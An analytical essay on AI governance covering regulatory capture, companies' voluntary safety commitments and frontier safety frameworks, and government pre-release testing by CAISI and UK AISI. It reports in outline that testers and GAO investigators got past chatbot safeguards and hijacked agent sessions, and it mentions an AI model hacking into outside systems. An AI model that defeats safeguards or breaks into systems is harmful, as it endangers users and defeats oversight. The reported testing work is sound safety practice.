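Ball's more original point is that groups other than AI companies might capture an AI regulator. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies could lose business to AI, and they are politically powerful. A single regulator would give them one place to lobby for rules that protect their incomes, such as a requirement that a licensed professional review an AI system's work. He cites a Nevada bill as an example. Such a rule could be a sensible precaution or a way of preserving fees, and its supporters would cite safety in either case.

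Ball concludes that legislatures should handle such conflicts openly instead of leaving them to a supposedly technical agency. But legislators receive campaign money, and the California privacy law and the revolving door in Congress are both examples of influence over them. Moving the decision to a legislature makes it more visible and gives voters someone to blame, but lobbyists can still influence it.

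### Remedies

Wei and colleagues present their remedies as preliminary. Their most urgent one is to build up government and civil society's own expertise, including full funding for NIST (CAISI's parent agency) and public computing infrastructure. An agency that can run its own tests depends less on a company's word and can more easily recognise when the company is right.

For the revolving door, they suggest stricter limits on the jobs officials can take after leaving government, and ethics offices that understand the AI industry. But the limits could leave an agency that badly needs experts with fewer of them, because an AI researcher may refuse a two-year government post if it rules out most jobs in the field afterwards. Higher salaries and better careers in government would make officials less tempted to leave for industry without deterring recruits.

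Academics, think tanks and auditors need sources of money, computing power and data that companies don't control. Civil society groups need access to policymaking before anyone writes the first draft, because that draft settles much of what follows. Formal roles for watchdogs and public advocates would help, and tripartism is a more demanding version of the same idea. Wei and colleagues warn that wider participation also slows policy down, which is a serious drawback when the technology changes within months. A standing advocate with its own technical staff might be quicker than a new consultation for every rule.

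Disclosure is the most popular remedy for regulatory capture, but it is probably also the most overrated. A European interviewee thought that publishing lobbyists' meetings with officials would be slightly effective at best, and most of the experts doubted that transparency would be enough to curb industry influence. Publishing the reasons for a decision may do more. If an agency had to explain in writing why it rejected its own staff's safety advice, a captured official would have to invent an argument that outsiders could check. The requirement would add little work for an honest official.

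The influence of status and shared assumptions is the hardest channel of capture to counter, and many interviewees considered targeted measures against it more or less hopeless. Agencies can't forbid officials to admire the people who build the technology, but they can recruit from varied backgrounds and warn staff about the problem.

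## Have companies kept their voluntary promises?

Companies' voluntary commitments can affect policy even when nobody enforces them, because lawmakers may use them as a model for regulation. A government may reasonably put off legislating if companies keep such promises, but the public gains nothing from the delay if companies break them or if nobody can tell whether they were kept.

### Four tests for a promise

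An outsider can check a promise easily if it has four features:

- It names a specific act. Anyone can establish whether a company has hired an auditor, but people can argue for ever about whether it has "prioritised" safety.
- It has a date. Without one, a company that has done nothing can always say it is working on it.
- It names a verifier, someone other than the company who will find out what happened and report it.
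- Breaking it costs the company something, such as money, a contract or permission to sell a product.

The verifier and the consequences of a breach correspond to detection and punishment in the enforcement game. Even if a promise fails all four tests, a company may keep it because its executives believe in it or its staff insist, but outsiders won't know whether it has.

### The 2023 White House commitments

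Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked all 16 companies against the text of the commitments.

The commitments did badly on the four tests. Some promises were specific, such as including AI systems in existing bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Others, such as "protecting children", were vague. The commitments set no deadlines, named nobody to monitor them and included no penalty for breaking them.

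The July version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than the industry's frontier at the time. Read literally, it let a company that stayed behind its rivals keep releasing models that the commitments didn't cover. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using excerpts from the commitments. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The study used only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, and excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis.

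The mean score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI came top with 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic (80.0), Google (76.7) and Microsoft (73.3). Apple came last with 13.3 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The averages for each commitment varied just as widely:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can identify them | 92% |
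| Reporting publicly on models' capabilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing safety information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | 35% |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report faults | 34% |
| Protecting model weights from theft | 23% or 17% |

The top score, for marking audio and images, overstates the industry's performance because it includes many companies that got full credit for not making models that produce either. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 83.9 percent, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

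Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The paper gives two average scores for weight security, 17 percent in its abstract and 22.9 percent in its results. They differ because the lower one counts Palantir's score as zero, as in the paper's text, and the higher one counts it as 100 percent, as in the table. Weight security ranks last either way, and the overall mean barely changes.

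Companies scored even lower on some individual indicators. Wang and colleagues found no company that had supported initiatives to help citizens understand the technology. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had shared non-public safety information with the government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, and only those two had red-teamed their models for every kind of risk on the White House's list.

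### Disclosure and conduct

A score of 53 percent means that, for about half of the indicators, researchers who searched thoroughly could find the company's own evidence that it had done what it promised. Companies may have kept more or fewer of their promises than the score suggests.

Companies' conduct may have been better than their scores suggest, because only the commitment on public reporting obliged them to publish anything. A company with excellent security that never mentioned it would score zero, and it might have good reason to keep quiet, since a detailed description of its defences could help a thief. But at least one company met each of the three indicators on weight security, so companies can evidently disclose something without revealing too much.

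Companies' conduct may have been worse than their scores suggest, because the researchers accepted companies' statements as evidence and gave credit for useful steps even when a company's other actions contradicted them. For example, Meta got its point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

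Wang and colleagues describe an earlier check by Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review that reached similar conclusions. A year after the first promises, she asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. She found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and spending on safety research, but less progress on sharing information and on reporting. The agreement between the two studies is less reassuring than it may seem, because her evidence also came largely from the companies.

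Neither study can show whether the promises changed anything, because AI companies publish nothing comparable to the emissions data that King and Lenox used to study Responsible Care. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4 percent and the other ten companies 40.7 percent, whereas Responsible Care attracted the dirtier firms. But membership may not have improved anyone's behaviour, since the Forum's members are some of the largest developers and may have more to publish and more people to write it up.

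Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define what counts as completion, fit each company's business and let the public verify the result, for example through a report after six months. They note that the White House's 2024 commitments on sexual images made without consent already gave Meta and Microsoft different duties, based on the platforms each runs.

### The Seoul commitments

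At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a promise that was much easier to check. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it tests its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The promise had no official verifier but hardly needed one, since anyone could look at a company's website.

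METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025. METR has a stake in the subject because it proposed such policies in 2023. Ten of the twelve had signed at Seoul: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two, Magic and Nvidia, were not among the original signatories. Ten months after the deadline, six of the original 16 are not on the list: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

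Ten out of 16 is a fair result for a promise with no penalty, and the ten include the best-known American developers. But publishing a framework is only useful if the framework commits the company to something, and METR's comparison shows how much they differ:

| Element | Frameworks that have it, out of 12 | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| A procedure for updating the framework | 12 | None |
| Some form of oversight or accountability | 12 | None |
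| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds that trigger new safeguards | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

The typical framework also became weaker as more companies adopted one. The first framework dates from September 2023, before the Seoul summit. METR's original comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies, all of which had capability thresholds and conditions for halting both development and deployment. By December 2025 there were twelve, but several of the new ones lacked at least one of these elements. Cohere's framework, for example, is mainly about malware, child sexual exploitation, discrimination and insecure code, and has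 little to do with catastrophic risk.

The wording often lets the company judge whether it has kept its promise. OpenAI's framework bars the company from releasing a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently" minimised the risks. xAI's document describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". Meta's wording is firmer. It says "we will stop development" if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta can't reduce the risk. An outsider could tell whether Meta had stopped, but Meta decides whether a model has reached the threshold.

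### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In December 2025, Anthropic was one of the eight companies on METR's list that said when they would halt development. It replaced the policy that said this, its Responsible Scaling Policy, with a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. The new version relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports, and drops the pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

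The reason, as Semafor's headline suggests, was competition, and the argument is respectable. A developer that stops alone falls behind, and the world still gets dangerous models almost as soon. On this view, the old pledge would have hurt the company without making anyone safer, and withdrawing it was more honest than leaving in place a promise the company no longer expected to honour.

The newsletter Transformer headlined its article on the change "The end of voluntary pauses". The critics' best answer is that the pledge mattered most in a close race, which is when it no longer applies. A company with a comfortable lead can pause without being overtaken, so it needs a promise least. Anthropic also had strong rivals when it first made the pledge, so competition was not new. And if every leading developer adopted Anthropic's condition, no two close competitors would pause, because each could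 cite the other as its reason to continue.

The critics are right that the change reduced the pledge's value, even if Anthropic is right that pausing alone would achieve little. Together, these points make a strong case against relying on any single company's promise to stop. Amodei later proposed joint checkpoints to try to solve this problem.

Judged by the four tests, the old pledge named a specific act and had a trigger instead of a date. But Anthropic decided whether its own safeguards were adequate, and nobody could penalise it for deciding wrongly. It could also rewrite the pledge before the trigger was reached. All twelve frameworks on METR's list can be revised under their own terms, so the other companies could do the same. The new condition is even harder to check, because an outsider would have to know how far Anthropic is ahead of its competitors, taking their unreleased models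 into account.

Anthropic changed its pledge openly, which is better than breaking it in secret, and Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI had no such pledge. But a legislator who had thought a law unnecessary because of Anthropic's pledge was no better off than if the company had broken it.

Companies sometimes stop, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. But that attack was public, so the pause is weak evidence that a company would stop over a worrying test result that only its staff had seen.

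### The White House Accord's four layers

Six companies signed the Accord: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. All but xAI had also made the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon had made those commitments too and came to the White House meeting, but they didn't sign the Accord.

According to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that the company leaders had drafted the principles themselves. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, relayed reports that Zuckerberg pitched the idea at a state dinner for Xi Jinping and then wrote the draft. This is unusually direct agenda-setting, though it doesn't make the principles bad.

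The Accord has four layers, which Infosecurity Magazine set out. On 3 December the companies and the president's task force agreed dates for all of them, as CNA reported:

| Layer | What the company should do | Date agreed on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensure that models don't hack into systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
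| Internal checking team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the controls, receive reports from the teams and auditors, and ensure that the company fixes problems | "Will aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

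These promises are better than those of 2023 on two of the tests, because forming a team and hiring an auditor are specific acts and now have deadlines. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quoted Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement", which seems fair. None of the deadlines had arrived by 4 December, so it was too early to say whether any company would meet them.

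The order of the dates is a weakness. The auditors are due a month before the standards they will presumably audit against. A good auditor could use that month to help improve the standards, but a company could instead hire one willing to accept whatever standards the company writes. The board committee's target date is the day the standards are due, so at its first meeting the committee may be able to confirm that the controls have been written, but hardly that they work.

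The Accord is much weaker on verification. None of the published accounts mentions a duty to publish what the external auditor reports to the board. Amodei and Altman's separate pledges to admit embedded evaluators could add a more independent check at two of the six companies. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run the task force's working group on the Accord, according to Stan. That group is the obvious body to check whether each company has met its deadlines and publish the results, but it has not publicly committed to doing so.

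The part of the Accord that covers models breaking into other people's systems may be easier to verify than the rest, because the victim has a good chance of noticing and a strong reason to say so, as Hugging Face did. The other controls have no outside party in a similar position to notice a failure. If a company fails to monitor a model for biological risks, for example, there may be no sign of it until the model helps someone do serious harm.

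The Accord also has no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding" and argued that "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake". A serious incident could indeed ruin a company, but it would do so whether or not the company had signed, and a company that skipped its audit and had no accident would lose nothing. The risk of an accident therefore gives companies a reason to be careful, but much less reason to keep this particular promise.

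It is also unclear how much the Accord adds. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* noted that the companies were already taking some of the Accord's steps in some form, or had already promised to. By December 2025, all six signatories, counting Google through Google DeepMind, had published safety frameworks that included some kind of oversight. Even if every signatory keeps its promises on time, observers may not know what any of them would have done without the Accord.

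### Groundwork for law, or a substitute for it?

Supporters of voluntary promises often describe them as a first step. The 2023 commitments were explicitly meant to last only until regulations covering the same issues came into force. The Accord is more tentative: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Zuckerberg told reporters that the Accord was "a start" and wouldn't be the only thing the companies ever did.

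Safety frameworks are the best evidence for this reading. METR proposed the idea in 2023, companies tried it, 16 of them endorsed it at Seoul, and legislators then adopted it. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. Signatories to the EU's code of practice commit to defining measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. Legislators could look at a dozen existing frameworks before deciding what to require. Wang and colleagues also count companies' ability to try different approaches as an advantage of voluntary measures.

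Laws built on voluntary promises can inherit their weaknesses. The California statute requires developers to describe their thresholds but lets them choose what those thresholds are, so a company with a vague framework has less to comply with than one with a strict framework. Still, the statute improves on the voluntary Seoul commitments because a company that ignores its own published framework is now breaking the law.

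Evidence from Washington suggests the opposite. Companies have made two sets of promises in a little over three years, and the country still has no federal statute on frontier models. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, called the Accord a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposed and Congress was deadlocked over. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting in October, according to a White House account that Stan cited.

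House Speaker Mike Johnson justified not legislating by saying that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative proposals that a House task force had drawn up, and that consensus was "elusive". Computing thresholds do go out of date quickly, but technological progress is a poor argument against codifying the Accord. A duty to hire an independent auditor or set up a board committee doesn't depend on how companies train their models, so it would make as much sense in five years as it does now.

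Outside experts were divided. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told AP that the Accord was meant to balance regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing", and pointed to the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, thought that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. He didn't explain why a promise would get in the way of any of these, but it plausibly could. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company seem to be doing a lot when it has changed nothing, and legislators who believe that appearance will see less need to act.

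The same kind of promise has laid the groundwork for regulation in California and Brussels but has, at least so far, been a substitute for it in Washington. The difference lies mostly with the governments, since a legislature that wants to regulate can base a law on a promise, while one that doesn't can use the promise as an excuse not to act.

Companies' intentions are harder to judge, but members of Congress could learn something about them by putting the Accord's four layers into a short bill and asking each signatory to support it. A company that already intends to do these things would lose little and would gain the assurance that its rivals had to do them too. Refusal wouldn't prove bad faith, because a law exposes companies to lawsuits over honest mistakes and is harder to revise than a promise. But a company that refused would at least have to say which of its commitments it didn't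 want to be legally bound by.

The task force's 120 days began on 15 October and end on 12 February 2027, twelve days after the last of the Accord's deadlines. By then it could publish which companies had met the deadlines and recommend that Congress make the four layers compulsory. If the task force does neither, it will be much harder to believe that the Accord was meant as a first step.

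## Government testing by agreement

A government that tests a company's models gets its own evidence about them, rather than relying on what the company chose to write in its safety framework. It can run these tests before the models are released. CAISI and UK AISI both do such testing, but only with the company's consent.

### How a test works

An American test by agreement has five steps:

1. The company and CAISI sign a memorandum of understanding, which records what each side means to do but gives neither much to enforce in court.
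2. The company hands over a model, often before release. It chooses the version and the date.
3. Testers examine the model, frequently with its safeguards reduced or removed.
4. CAISI tells the company what it found.
5. The company decides what to fix and whether to release the model, even if CAISI has called it dangerous.

Commercial models refuse many dangerous requests, so a tester who gets a refusal can't tell whether the model was unable to answer or its safeguards stopped it. Testing the model without safeguards shows what it is able to do, and testing the finished product can then show how well the safeguards work. The first test matters even when the safeguards work well, because anyone who steals the model or defeats its filters can use its underlying abilities.

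According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements also allow testing in classified environments. A weapons expert can then compare a model's answers with secrets that most company engineers aren't allowed to see. Experts from other agencies can take part and give feedback through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce.

### From two companies to five

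The first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The Trump administration kept them but renegotiated the terms. NIST says the new versions reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI Action Plan. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson told Axios that the two older partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

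NIST's announcement doesn't list the terms that changed, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies gained or lost by the renegotiation. The stated purposes now include understanding "the state of international AI competition", which has little to do with whether a given model is safe. But Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes the core work, testing for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks, as largely unchanged. The article also states that every major American frontier lab now takes part, but Meta was not among the five companies.

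NIST said in May that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. It didn't say it had published them, and only a handful of full reports seem to be public. The American and British institutes wrote two of these together in late 2024, one on an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other on OpenAI's o1. The best-known later report covers models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Without a full list, outsiders can't work out the exact share published or learn whether the unpublished results were reassuring.

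It looks bad for an agency to publish the faults of a foreign competitor but not those of its domestic partners, though there is an innocent explanation. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so CAISI needed no permission to test them and owed the company no confidentiality. An American developer that lends an unreleased model will want to protect its trade secrets, and publishing some results would help attackers. These are good reasons to leave details out of a report, but they don't justify withholding the general result or the fact that a test took place.

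By mid-2026, CAISI had reportedly been told to publish nothing. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials asking them to let it resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that published findings help American developers and steer buyers away from unsafe Chinese models. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) still described the centre as having stopped publishing.

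### The British institute

UK AISI also depends on voluntary access, but it has much more to work with:

| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Access to unreleased models | By agreement | By agreement |
| Annual budget | $10 million | About eight times as much |
| Staff | A small team, with only an acting director in November 2026 | More than 100 technical staff, by its own account |
| Publication | Stopped in 2026 | Reports on individual models and on general trends |

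The difference in leadership may matter as much as the money. CAISI's director was hired and fired within days in April 2026, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been standing in since.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, shows what a government tester can publish without revealing secrets. AISI's testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined, but the time they needed to get around safeguards against biological misuse had risen from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. A legislator can learn from this that safeguards are improving but that none is reliable. The report mostly left the models anonymous, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate but also makes it harder for readers to tell careless developers from careful ones.

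The British institute's access to models has never been secure, because companies can refuse it whatever the institute's budget. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had not yet let it test models before release, several months after agreeing to do so at the Bletchley Park summit. Access has since improved, and Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reported that Microsoft had announced a British agreement alongside its American one.

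### Flaws that testers found and companies fixed

The best evidence that these partnerships make products safer comes from September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described what government testers had found.

CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and found two previously unknown security flaws. OpenAI's engineers had at first thought the flaws were harmless because of other protections. But when CAISI's testers combined them with a different kind of attack, they could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

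UK AISI tested the protections that stop OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI gave the testers non-public information about how the protections worked, and the testers submitted more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI said that some reports led to engineering fixes and others to changes in how it enforced its policies.

Testers from the two institutes probed the filters that Anthropic uses against dangerous requests to Claude. They found one weakness serious enough that Anthropic redesigned part of the system instead of just patching it.

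These are real improvements, and the first case is a particularly good argument for partnership because the company had looked at the same flaws and misjudged them. But all three accounts come from the companies, which had good reason to publicise their successes. The repairs were also fairly cheap. None of the accounts describes a company giving up a product over a government tester's finding, so they don't show how a company would respond to one that cost it months of sales.

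*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a broader study by Stephen Casper and others that the Belfer Center published in November 2026, gives a less favorable picture. It collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and other evaluators since March 2023 and identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of these, or 86 percent, it found no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a new safeguard that the company linked to the finding. Findings influenced policy in 40 cases, only one of which involved binding action.

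The 86 percent figure shows that the public usually can't find out whether anyone acted on a warning. A duty to respond in writing would fix that with little effort. The figure doesn't measure how many faults remain, because a company may repair one quietly or fix it in the next model without mentioning who noticed it. It also combines government testers with others who may have had no agreement with the company.

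### What a voluntary test can miss

Testers have little time. The 2024 reports on Claude and o1 warned that the testers had worked for a limited period with finite resources. Outside evaluators have the same complaint, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes companies demanding "razor-thin" turnaround times from them. A short test still gives good evidence of any flaw it finds, but finding none is weak evidence of safety, because an attacker will have months to look.

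Test results also go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that companies frequently update their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess them. Even a test before release comes too late to prevent an accident like the Hugging Face attack, which mostly involved an internal research model.

Testing methods are also immature, particularly for AI agents. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Older methods check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, so they can miss a serious mistake along the way.

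In June 2026 President Trump added a second testing track, run by security agencies. His executive order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. The NSA decides which models are "covered", and developers may then give the government access to them for up to 30 days before first releasing them to selected partners. According to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026), the order explicitly states that it creates no power to require a licence or clearance.

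One aim of the arrangement is to let developers fix flaws before release, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. But according to Budd's letter, the NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a finding may reveal what American intelligence knows. Still, developers can't fix flaws they aren't told about, so the NSA could defeat the purpose of the tests by being too cautious about sharing.

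The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch its errors. The essay proposes using federally funded research centres that already do classified work and take no money from AI developers. This seems a sensible compromise, because it would add an independent check without making the tests public.

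Outsiders know little about the cyber tests. When the White House finalised them in August, an official did not immediately say what measures the government would use or how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*).

The government can still intervene when testing is voluntary. Shortly after the June order, it banned foreigners from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5, a step that the Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic and a possible preview of how the administration would regulate AI. A company could accept a voluntary test and still face a sudden restriction under some other power. That is bad for cooperation, since a company is more likely to share an alarming result if it knows in advance what the government will do with it.

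### The state's own conflict of interest

The government has a stake in the results of these tests. As a customer, it has reason to hope the models it buys do well, and it also wants American developers to beat Chinese ones. A damaging result may slow a company that the president is promoting.

The government's interest in promoting the industry has already affected policy. Trump had planned to sign a version of the June order on 21 May but delayed over concern that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The order he eventually signed kept many of the same features, so the delay is limited evidence of that effect. CAISI is the industry's main contact in government and is also supposed to find fault with the industry's products. Britain has a milder version of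 this problem. In 2025 its government signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI about using AI in public services while its institute was testing their models.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is a useful comparison because it works for Congress. MeriTalk reported that in covert tests, GAO investigators got past the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT and obtained usable information for planning an attack from each in less than 12 hours. The developers of all four have agreements with CAISI. CAISI may have found the same weaknesses and reported them privately, or it may have missed them. The public learned of them only from the GAO, which published its conclusion but withheld its methods.

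### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In 2026 the government's roles as tester and customer openly conflicted. Anthropic had refused to loosen restrictions on its models because Amodei was concerned that the military could use them for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. In February, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security. In March, the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, which can keep its products out of defence work.

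Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different legal provisions. The courts disagreed about how the government had behaved:

| Court | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Federal district court in San Francisco, August 2026 | For Anthropic | The government wanted to punish the company for its criticism |
| Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., 25 September 2026 | For the Pentagon, by 2 votes to 1 | The department could reasonably fear that Anthropic's restrictions would make Claude unreliable |

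In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model. The majority in Washington said it did not dispute her conclusions, but that the provision before it depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

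The September ruling let the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department. It did not bar the company from the rest of the federal government, and Lin's decision on the parallel designation remained in force. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

The Pentagon's concern was reasonable for a customer. A commander can't depend on a system that may refuse an order during an operation, and no company has a right to a military contract. But the Pentagon could have addressed that concern by buying from another company. The designation went further by also affecting contractors' work, and Lin's finding about the motive for the parallel action is hard to reconcile with ordinary purchasing.

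The most awkward part of the case for the testing partnerships is that the tester and the customer can judge the same feature in opposite ways. An evaluator would probably count a built-in refusal to help with mass surveillance as a safeguard, but the Pentagon saw it as evidence of risk. A developer has no obvious way to please both the evaluator and the Pentagon, which has more money.

The dispute also seems to have affected CAISI. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost his job as its director after four days. Tom's Hardware cites a Washington Post report that the quarrel made White House officials worry about his ties to Anthropic. Such ties are a fair concern when a regulator has just left a company he will test, and Burns's decision to give up his Anthropic equity suggests he saw the problem. But the officials could have considered this before they hired him. His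 successors have reason to think that keeping the job depends partly on how White House officials feel about a particular company.

However, Anthropic's testing agreement was still "ongoing" in May, two months after the designation, and three more companies had just signed agreements. These companies may have trusted CAISI to stay out of the Pentagon's disputes, or they may have wanted to keep the government's favor. No public evidence suggests that the dispute changed a test result, but CAISI doesn't publish its results, so there would be no such evidence even if it had.

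### A compulsory test that cannot stop a release

OpenAI has proposed making CAISI's tests a legal requirement. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June, calls on Congress to make CAISI permanent, fund it properly and let it hire quickly at competitive salaries. Once CAISI had enough expertise, the developers of the most capable models would have to submit them for testing before release. CAISI would assess each model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not block the release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

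A critical edition of OpenAI's blueprint, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, appeared on 18 June. In it, Khan (2026) reproduces the blueprint and comments on each provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank.

Khan mainly objects that "mandatory" here means something close to "advisory". She thinks publicity before release and liability afterwards would work for most risks, but they fail for catastrophes because a lawsuit can't undo one. The deadline makes the problem worse because it weakens companies' duty most when CAISI is busiest.

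Suppose, using invented numbers, that the law allows 30 days for testing and CAISI has two teams that each need all 30 days to test one model. If five developers submit models in the same week, three of the models will reach the public without a finished test. Developers could submit at the same time without coordinating, because competitors often hurry to answer each other's releases. A developer could also use up the 30 days by answering questions slowly, unless the period began only once it had supplied everything the testers needed.

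More money would help. Khan says a draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times what it gets now, and that expert staff would be the hardest thing to hire with it. She also suggests giving CAISI a limited extension when it is late. The extension is the better fix, because it protects companies from endless delay without rewarding them when the tester is overloaded.

OpenAI's reasons for the deadline have some merit. Without one, a government could block a product by denying resources to the agency that has to test it, or by leaving a disfavoured company at the back of the queue. The proposal would also improve on the present agreements in two ways. Companies would have to disclose findings and responses, which would fill the gap the Belfer Center's study found. Federal agencies could use a frontier system only if it had undergone a recognised evaluation, so a developer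 that relied on a missed deadline might lose government customers.

The proposal leaves a lot of influence with the industry. CAISI would work with developers to design its methods for measuring how much AI systems contribute to AI research, relying partly on figures the developers supply. Khan thinks this could matter more than the statute, because whoever designs a benchmark helps decide what counts as dangerous. She wants CAISI to publish its methods, have them independently validated and keep the final say over them. OpenAI also wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress did so before CAISI's tests were ready, the country could lose working state rules and have nothing to replace them.

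Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed a stricter scheme, even as it was fighting the Pentagon in court. As Khan describes it, the government would test models much as the Federal Aviation Administration tests aircraft, and could block or reverse the release of one that failed. Of the powers discussed here, only this one could keep a dangerous model off the market against its developer's wishes.

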